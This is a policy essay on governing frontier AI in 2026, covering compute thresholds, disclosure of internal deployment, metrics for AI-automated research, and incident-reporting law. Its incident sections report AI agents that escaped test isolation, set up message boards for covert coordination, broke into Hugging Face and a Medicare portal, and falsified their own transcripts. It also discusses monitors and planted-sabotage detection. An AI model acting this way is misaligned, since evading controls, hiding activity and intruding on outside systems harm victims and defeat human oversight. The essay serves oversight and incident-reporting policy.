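These difficulties help explain why legislators preferred to count training compute. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and a model can't lower the figure by cheating or by recognising a test. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the approach suited a period when companies improved their models mainly through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Regulators could track chips and energy use and predict roughly how good the next model would be, and they had only a few large companies to watch.

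Caputo argued in January 2025 that this period might be ending. Companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs and were turning to longer reasoning instead. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers "cumulative" training compute, and Caputo thinks lawyers would have to stretch that term quite far to include gains from longer reasoning. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but he expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the law implies, because officials have limited time and can use it to decide which models to examine.

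Perplexity figures that OpenAI released for its models in November 2026 partly support him. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet METR's time horizon had already grown more than 40-fold by GPT-5. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came from later stages of training and from reasoning.

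Pretraining then began to improve again, with a large gain between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so Caputo's "wall" did not last at OpenAI. Compute is still not a good proxy for capability, however. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, argued that perplexity would be a better basis than compute for pacing AI development, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. These efficiency gains weaken the compute thresholds in the EU and state laws, just as they would weaken a fixed cap on compute.

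Perplexity has its own problems as a legal threshold. It depends on how a developer divides text into tokens and which text the developer uses for the test. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text was small. Regulators could fix some of this by giving every developer the same secret text and measuring uncertainty per character instead of per token. Perplexity would still miss most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because it covers only pretraining.

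Training compute remains useful as a first filter for deciding which developers must run tests and keep records, but it is a poor measure of what a particular model can do. Astra's 12 scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%, although the training compute was the same for all of them.

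## Records of models used inside the company before release

ARC Prize could test GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI was releasing it, but a company can use a model for its own research long before release. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development, and that OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's programming agent, to monitor and debug Codex training runs.

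Release is a poor time to begin scrutinizing a model because the company may already have been using it for months. Suppose a company finishes training a model in July and plans to release it the following January. In those six months, the model may have written much of the company's code, generated training data for its successor and graded the successor's tests. If officials discover in January that the model inserts subtle errors into code, they can stop the release, but the errors may already have damaged the successor.

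*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that pharmaceutical companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols and results before and during testing, while most duties on AI developers begin at release. The comparison is imperfect because a drug trial affects patients from its first day, whereas people could once assume that a model on a company's own computers affected nobody outside. That assumption has looked weak since July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

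Outsiders also know little about how companies decide to start using a model internally. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers have become more open about external releases, but that far less is known about their rules for internal use. It cites researchers who suspect that many companies have no such rules.

### Four risks that need different records

An employee could use a model to plan a crime, or a few executives could use it to gain power that nobody outside the company can check. To judge the risk of insider misuse, a regulator needs to know who has access, what they are allowed to do with the model and whether anyone reviews the logs.

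Outsiders may steal a model before the company releases it. This is particularly troubling because those who would have to defend against the stolen copy, such as hospitals and banks, may not know what it can do. The records relevant to this risk describe the company's security and the model's most dangerous abilities.

The model may also behave in ways that nobody intended. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model used for AI research could manipulate safety experiments, insert weaknesses into code or corrupt its successor's training data. A regulator would want to know what the model can do without approval and how much of its work people check.

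Faster AI research is a different kind of risk because a company could improve its models faster than governments can respond, even if the models obey their instructions and nobody steals them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, add that dangerous abilities may arrive before the defences against them, partly because progress in safety is harder to measure and so may be harder to automate. Securing a model and monitoring its behaviour do little to reduce this risk, so a regulator would need to know how quickly the company's models are improving and how much of the improvement comes from AI.

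### What Charnock and colleagues would have developers disclose

Earlier writers usually defined internal deployment as making a system available only to the company that built it. Charnock and colleagues instead define an internally deployed model as one that carries out "privileged tasks" inside the company, meaning tasks that materially shape its research, development or operational infrastructure. Examples include AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems.

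The two definitions of internal deployment give different results once a model is released. Under the older definition, a model that helps to train its successor stops counting as internally deployed once customers can buy it, although its work inside the company has not changed. Under the new definition, it still counts. The new definition excludes a finished model that sits unused on a server, even though someone could steal it. Charnock and colleagues treat "unreleased models" as a separate problem, so a law aimed at theft would have to cover them separately.

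They sort the information into four categories, and consider what could go wrong if developers disclosed it:

| Category | Sample questions | Risk of answering | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones, for instance in cyberattacks? What share of internal computing goes to running them? | Reveals research strategy or an unannounced model, and may provoke rivals to speed up | Tell regulators and auditors first, publish after a short delay, and give summary figures |
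| Usage | What tasks do the models do? Do they work unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | Reveals working methods, gives rivals ideas, and attracts criticism | Publish a general description and give trusted third parties the details |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place? Has the company tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors? | Helps attackers, or the model itself, find weaknesses | Publish general accounts and send sensitive details through secure channels |
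| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit? Who has access? How does it respond to worrying behaviour? | Exposes poor management, and may discourage the company from examining itself | Publish summaries and keep detailed reviews confidential |

If the share of a company's computing that goes to internally deployed models rose from 10% to 60% in six months, outsiders would have reason to think that the company was relying on those models much more heavily, even without test scores. The same information could also prompt a competitor to speed up its own work. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest normalised figures, which could show the change without revealing the total amount of computing, or a private report where no safe summary is possible.

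They distinguish between safeguards that shape a model's behaviour in training, which companies can usually describe safely, and systems that catch particular violations. Publishing exactly what a monitor looks for would help people evade it.

These remedies protect trade secrets better than they protect a company from embarrassment. A confidential report keeps a secret from competitors, but it can't stop a regulator from concluding that the company's practices are bad. Charnock and colleagues concede this and reply that developers benefit from finding problems early. A company as a whole does benefit over several years, but that may not persuade a manager who has to finish a model this month.

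They would give priority to four disclosures that they consider useful and fairly cheap:

- the worrying behaviours the company monitors, and its planned responses
- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- the safety mitigations in place
- the share of training-process changes that a human expert reviews, and how

This selection is sensible for unintended behaviour. It is weaker for misuse by insiders because it leaves out who has access. It is also weaker for faster research because it leaves out how companies divide their computing power. A regulator that adopted only these four would learn a lot about whether the company was monitoring its models, but much less about outside oversight of the company.

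Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular report to an extra section in a system card, because internal use continues between releases. They propose a new report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. If a company reported on 1 January 2027 and on 20 January let its models start training runs without approval, it would report again then rather than in April. The company would have to decide what counts as significant, though, and frequent reporting could make the reports careless. They discuss making the length of each report depend on how much the risk has changed, so that a quarter with little change needs only a short update.

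They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because the reports create a written record. This seems too optimistic. A written record deters lying only if someone can later compare it with what happened, and inside a private company that comparison usually requires a leak, an incident or an outside reviewer.

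### What the law requires, and what it leaves open

California's SB 53 comes closest to the regular report that Charnock and colleagues want. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the Office. New York's RAISE Act also requires confidential quarterly summaries. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must also explain in its published framework how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but the law doesn't define "extensively".

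The EU Code of Practice is more concrete, requiring a model report to describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But because the report's timing depends on the model's release, the AI Office in the July-to-January example might learn nothing about the six months of internal use until January or later.

Neither text lists the facts a developer must give about internal use. Suppose two companies each use a powerful unreleased model to write most of their training code. The first tells California officials that it has assessed the risk from internal use, found it low, and has monitoring in place. The second adds that 400 employees have access, that the model typically works for six hours without human direction, and that experts review 30% of its changes to the training process. Both could plausibly have met the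 requirement to send a summary, but only the second has given officials anything to question or to compare with the next quarter's summary.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also does not cover AI speeding up research. If AI doubled the speed of a company's research and the company judged that this made none of the listed catastrophes more likely, the quarterly summary would not have to mention it, and officials relying on the summaries could miss it.

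The state may not need a new law to improve matters. It could publish a template based on the questions from Charnock and colleagues and ask developers to use it. Companies could refuse, but several already publish some of the answers, so a refusal would be informative.

### Measuring how much AI research AI does

Tests of a model's ability can't show how much a company relies on it. In January 2026, CSET's *When AI Builds AI* said that the available evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that benchmarks can't show how much companies rely on their models, and argued that the public needs direct evidence from inside companies.

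Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to supply that evidence. Besides the extent of automation and the pace of progress, they want to track an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by giving people more time and better tools for checking, or it could widen it by producing more work than anyone can read. Six of the metrics show the sort of records a company would have to keep:

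| Metric | What a change could reveal | How it could mislead | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' use of time | People are moving from doing research to directing and checking AI | Company priorities also change, and software can't see thinking done away from a screen | Low to moderate |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | AI is influencing which models the company trains or deploys | Staff may play down its role | High |
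| Defects in AI-produced work | Errors are getting past reviewers | Companies may define a defect differently | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | The models need closer oversight | Models may hide their attempts | Moderate to high |
| Planted sabotage that monitors catch | Oversight is getting stronger or weaker | It doesn't show whether a model would try this unprompted | Low to moderate |
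| Number of AI researchers | AI may be replacing people | Hiring also depends on funding, and can rise before full automation | Moderate to high |

The remaining metrics include scores on research tasks, computing's share of research spending, and lists of what AI systems are allowed to do without approval.

Chan and colleagues stress that the metrics work best in combination. Suppose a company detects 40 attempts at subversion in one quarter and 10 in the next, but its monitors caught 90% of planted sabotage in the first quarter and only 20% in the second. The real number of attempts may then have risen from about 44 to 50. This estimate assumes that monitors catch real and planted attempts equally often, which may be wrong, but the count of detected attempts alone would be much more misleading.

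Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting systems, possibly limited to industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. Totals would make companies more willing to take part, but they could hide what a regulator is looking for. If one of five companies automated its research very quickly while the other four did not change, the average would rise only modestly. Officials should at least see each company's figures, even if they publish only the total.

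The metrics also have no threshold for concern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues set no level at which automation becomes excessive, and that Anthropic has proposed none for its own metrics. It mentions another approach, a compulsory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. To enforce it, officials would mainly need reliable dates, which are easier to record than degrees of automation.

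### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index measuring how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At the lowest level, AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, it collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it works without any human involvement.

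By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work and had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. The company examined internal records, including Slack messages, to produce the ratings.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* deserves credit for publishing figures that no law required. Its index is not independent, however, because Anthropic chose the records, designed the method, and used its own models to make the ratings. A model could overrate work that resembles its own or accept an engineer's boast on Slack as fact. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.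 Anthropic says it will give outside evaluators access to such data. As an easy first check, people who don't know the model's ratings could rate a random sample of the same tasks.

If the rating method stayed the same, a rise from 1% to 26% is too large to be explained by small rating errors. But it doesn't measure how much faster the research became. If the 26% refers to working time, and AI made that part of the work instantaneous while the rest stayed the same, the research would take 74% as long, a speedup of only 1.35 times. The true speedup could be higher because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower because people still have to supervise it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

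The same publication reported that Anthropic's automatic monitor checked more than a billion decisions by agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 actions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reached a human. This may be adequate if the software sorts the transcripts well, but the figures don't show whether it does. They leave out the share of planted sabotage that the monitors catch, which Chan and colleagues had proposed to measure.

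### Has AI doubled the speed of research?

Anthropic's August risk report found that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, however, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate.

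These findings appear to conflict, but they compare different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done at the same time without AI. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's estimates can be converted roughly into Anthropic's terms:

1. The rate of improvement rose from 1 to 1.9, an increase of 0.9.
2. METR attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, which is 0.72.
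3. Without that contribution, the rate would have been about 1.18.
4. 1.9 divided by 1.18 is about 1.6.

By this calculation, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6, so Anthropic's statement and METR's could both be right. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because AI was already helping before October 2025. The calculated figure is also close to the estimate of at least 1.5 in Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Zvi cites in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

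These numbers are all uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate when it analysed the data in other reasonable ways, and 1.4 times when it included all developers' models. The sources also cover different dates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and Anthropic had stronger models by October.

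Staff surveys are also hard to interpret. The Indian Express reports that employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR has found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Researchers also disagree about how to convert the answers into overall progress, because experiments need computing power, which doesn't grow when staff work faster. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the fourfold productivity gain it then observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that staff would only have to work about five times as fast. Twelvefold productivity would therefore mean much less than a doubling by Anthropic's estimate and more than a doubling by Redwood's.

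The amount of code merged is also an uncertain measure of how much coding agents increase researchers' output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

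A regulator should therefore ask for the underlying records, such as dated benchmark scores, computing use, staff numbers and survey questions, not just a single multiplier. Officials could then recalculate the multiplier when researchers understand the conversion better, as METR did with its time horizons.

### Disclosing that a capability exists, but not how

A simpler kind of disclosure might avoid some of this difficulty. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about SB 1047 jointly proposed that developers tell the public when they first observe a major new capability in a model. Each developer would define "major" in its own safety plan and would not have to explain how it had achieved the capability. A government institute could make the announcement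 without naming the company.

For example, the institute might announce that an unreleased model can now find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software without human help. Hospitals and banks could repair their systems sooner, and legislators would know that the danger had become real. Anthropic did something like this voluntarily when it disclosed a large advance in the cyber capabilities of its Mythos model before releasing it.

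Such an announcement could still help rivals even if the method stays secret, because they would know what is possible and where to look. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept most of the model's reasoning hidden. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a comparable model, R1. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already, and it could also study o1 as a product, so nobody can say how much the announcement contributed.

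METR's November assessment is a better test because it concerned unreleased models. Although parts of it were redacted, Anthropic let METR publish the overall rate of improvement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that revealing the causes risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). So Anthropic judged that it could reveal the result even though it was very worried about helping rivals.

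The result may still encourage competitors to automate their own research, as Charnock and colleagues fear disclosures of computing use might. This effect is probably modest while the leading companies are already openly trying to do so. It would be more serious if a company had found a method that others weren't pursuing. In that case, the company could tell the government immediately and the public after a delay, unless people needed the warning to protect themselves.

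Research plans are easier to protect, because a company can report that a model has reached a certain level at finding software flaws without revealing much about its design, its training data or what the company will build next. Computing budgets and model families reveal much more, so there is a good case for disclosing them only to officials. Withholding the company's name would add little protection, since so few companies train frontier models that competitors and journalists could often guess which one it was.

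Deciding when a developer has "observed" a capability is harder. METR and Anthropic examined the same models and could still disagree about whether they had crossed a warning threshold. A company could also avoid the duty by setting its thresholds high or delaying the test. Legislators could reduce such avoidance by requiring developers to test internal models on a fixed schedule, such as every 90 days, and to report even when they find nothing new.

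## Reporting incidents

Even when tests follow a fixed schedule, testers find only what they think to look for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software when about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The records of the incident provided evidence that the agents would cooperate against another company, which nobody had designed the test to find out.

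*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused real-world harm. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss. People can use incident records to prevent repeats, discover new risks, check whether safeguards work, and estimate insurance prices.

Incident records are poor evidence of how often something happens. If a company reports five break-ins in one quarter and ten in the next, its agents may be behaving worse, but it may also have run twice as many agents or improved its monitoring. A test repeated 1,000 times gives a rate under known conditions, so regulators need both incident reports and repeated tests. An incident can also show where to look in old test records. After OpenAI disclosed a breach, Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests, which it could do only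 because it had kept enough of the records. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

### From detection to shared lessons

Suppose that an AI agent, during a test at its developer, gets into a hospital's booking system and changes some appointments. A complete reporting system would then have seven steps:

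1. Someone detects the intrusion. This could be the hospital, the developer or an outside researcher.
2. Someone attributes it to a particular agent. The hospital may see only that the requests came from a rented server, so the developer has to match them with its own logs.
3. The developer preserves the evidence, including everything the agent wrote and did, its instructions, and the exact version of the model.
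4. The developer notifies the people who need to act. The hospital needs to know which appointments to check, while a regulator needs to know whether the agent is still running.
5. Investigators work out the cause, such as a badly isolated test or a task that the agent could not complete honestly.
6. The developer corrects the fault, and someone checks that the correction works.
7. Other developers learn enough to look for the same fault in their own systems.

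In practice the steps overlap. Preservation has to begin as soon as someone detects a problem, because a normal response to a compromised computer is to wipe it. Notification has to come before investigators have finished, so first reports will often be incomplete and sometimes wrong. If a law punishes honest mistakes in a first report, people will wait longer to file one.

### What developers must report, and when

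California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has four categories:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or removing them, that results in death or bodily injury
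- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the category on deception can apply before anyone suffers harm. A bill analysis from the California Legislature records that amendments in 2025 narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm. As a result, if criminals stole the weights of a frontier model, the theft would not be a critical safety incident in itself, and the developer might have nothing to report under these laws until someone was hurt.

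The EU Code of Practice has a broader reporting duty, which extends to serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, whether or not anyone is injured. The table compares the Code's deadlines with those in SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, and in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

| | EU Code of Practice | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
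|---|---|---|---|
| First report due | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 72 hours |
| The period starts when the developer | becomes aware of its model's involvement | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
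| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |
| Later reports | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that | Optional amendments | Optional amendments |
| Analysis of the cause | Required | Not required | Not required |

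If a developer learned on 1 March 2027 of a serious cyberattack by its model that qualified under all three sets of rules, it would have to report to New York by 4 March, to the AI Office by 6 March and to California by 16 March. New York's wording also leaves the least room for delay, because the 72 hours begin once the developer has facts that would support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred, even if it spends weeks deciding whether one did.

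Both states require a developer to report only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer and may review reports from members of the public. It keeps the reports confidential, and from January 2027 it must produce a yearly summary without company names. New York's first summary is due a year later and must include any changes to the law that officials recommend.

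New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the section on fines covers only large ones, so a smaller developer could apparently ignore the deadline without facing this penalty.

### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

The breach happened during tests of several OpenAI models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible. METR, Arnold and Llerena, and OpenAI's own account give the following dates:

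| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI system. They are also using it to leave one another messages. |
| 4–6 July | An outage leads OpenAI to investigate. It pauses some tests and replaces the system, which erases the messages. |
| 7 July | OpenAI approves restarting its experiments. |
| 8 July | Agents begin communicating again and set up a new message board. |
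| 11–12 July | About 700 agents take part in the attack on Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach and says that an autonomous AI agent carried it out. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents were its own. |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their findings. |

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. If the target had been a smaller company with weaker security, the public might have learned of the breach much later or never. The five days between the two disclosures also show why attribution matters. During that time, outsiders knew that an AI agent had broken into a widely used platform, but OpenAI had not yet told them whose it was.

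The events of late June and early July were a near miss. OpenAI's staff knew before 7 July that agents had obtained access they should not have had, and they fixed the weakness that had allowed it. None of the laws clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone, since no outsider had been harmed. A report to officials would probably not have prevented an attack that began a few days later. But it could have prompted someone to ask whether agents might find another way to communicate, and it would have given officials a dated account of what OpenAI knew.

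### What METR learned from the records

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to its offices for a total of six days. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and examined a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. From these they established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

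The records also changed the explanation of the attack. Early accounts held that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the software would score them. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and many of the agents involved had such a task. They had quickly found a way to produce the right answers, but thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, a check that OpenAI had not included. A correction that locked away the answers would therefore not have removed the agents' reason for the attack.

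METR reached this understanding only after OpenAI widened its access. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it supplied 1,196 transcripts selected with a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. METR then substantially revised its report. Investigators who receive only the records that match the developer's idea of what went wrong may struggle to discover that the idea was mistaken.

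To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. But many transcripts had gaps, so they covered only a bit over 90% of the activity. Other investigators could use this method to estimate how complete their records are without relying on the developer's word.

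### What METR could not establish

When OpenAI replaced its internal system on 6 July, it erased the earlier messages, and METR saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI attested that METR was missing no critical steps from the period in between. That may well be true, but METR could not check it. Replacing the system was a sensible way to protect it, but OpenAI could have copied the messages first.

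The agents might also have altered the records. METR found that more than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples it found were small experiments and easy to spot. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed the board significantly, but could not rule it out. This is a reason for developers to send logs immediately to a separate system that the agents cannot reach.

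The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, and an investigator needs reliable times to say who knew what and when. The investigators had to reconstruct the times and could check their method against only 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

METR also could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was prudent, but it prevented METR from recreating the situation to see how the model would behave. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour. A preservation rule should therefore cover the model as well as its logs, and give investigators secure access.

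The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so METR had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They made mistakes that METR noticed only later, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it on purpose. Using another developer's model would have reduced the worry about deliberate deception, but OpenAI would have had to share its secret transcripts with a competitor's system.

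Other questions went unanswered because METR and OpenAI had agreed to cover only seven, all about what the agents did and why. The agreed scope excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated. The agreed period also began on 26 June, although OpenAI acknowledged, according to Mission Local, that it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigation therefore provided much better evidence about the agents than about the company.

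METR worried that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate. It says this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reports. There were no known injuries and the financial damage was limited, which rules out the three categories that require harm. The agents' conduct matched SB 53's description of how a catastrophe might happen, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the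 damage was far below the law's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion.

The remaining possibility is deception, for which the law sets several conditions that must all be met. Arnold and Llerena considered these conditions in July and thought that the exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill and not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

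METR's report, published 16 days after the hearing, describes agents falsifying parts of their own transcripts, which makes the deception condition look easier to meet. Whether the incident showed an increase in catastrophic risk is still debatable. Hundreds of agents organising themselves despite their isolation could count as evidence that it did, but a break-in with no injuries could also be considered far from a catastrophe. Snow's reading was defensible, particularly given what was known at the time.

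A company may have to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the law requires a report. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is meant to produce that information. If the company decides that the law's conditions are not met, it files nothing, and officials may never get the chance to disagree. The wording is complicated enough that the Assembly committee's background paper for the hearing left out deception and described the duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI now wants a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

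GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The difference in the rules largely explains this, because the EU Code makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable even if no one is injured. The notice may not have been compulsory, though, since the EU's duties apply to providers that place models on the market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. A company in that position has a good reason to notify anyway, because reporting is much less trouble than a dispute with the regulator over whether it should have reported.

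### The Medicare portal and the cost of delay

Months can pass before anyone outside an AI company can act on an incident. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, between 72 and 101 days after the access.

Although the American deadlines did not apply to Australia, under California's deadline of 15 days from discovery, OpenAI would have been on time only if it had made the discovery on 26 August or later. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been late if it had made the discovery on any date in August, provided that it understood what it had found.

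Neither deadline would have shortened the month or more between the access and its discovery. A law can reduce that part of the delay only by requiring developers to monitor their agents and to search their logs for contact with outside systems. The delay matters to the victim because organisations often delete access logs after a fixed period. If the portal's operator kept its logs for 90 days, it would have deleted everything from before 12 June by the time OpenAI gave notice, and could not have checked OpenAI's account of those days against its own records.

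### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 Zaheed Kara of GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, made seven recommendations for state and EU law. The table lists each one with a weakness in the existing arrangements and the main difficulty in carrying it out.

| Recommendation | Existing weakness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI had no clear duty to report the events of June | A very large number of events might count |
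| Include incidents in training, testing and internal use | State law covers few of them unless someone is hurt | Some tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR investigated by invitation and within agreed limits | Few people are qualified |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI did | Criminals could remove or fake an agent's identification |
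| Specify what data developers must preserve | A repair erased the earliest messages | Transcripts are bulky and contain secrets |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Companies fear that reports will be used against them | Protection might shield negligence |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | The state laws require no plan after an incident | Details may help attackers or rivals |

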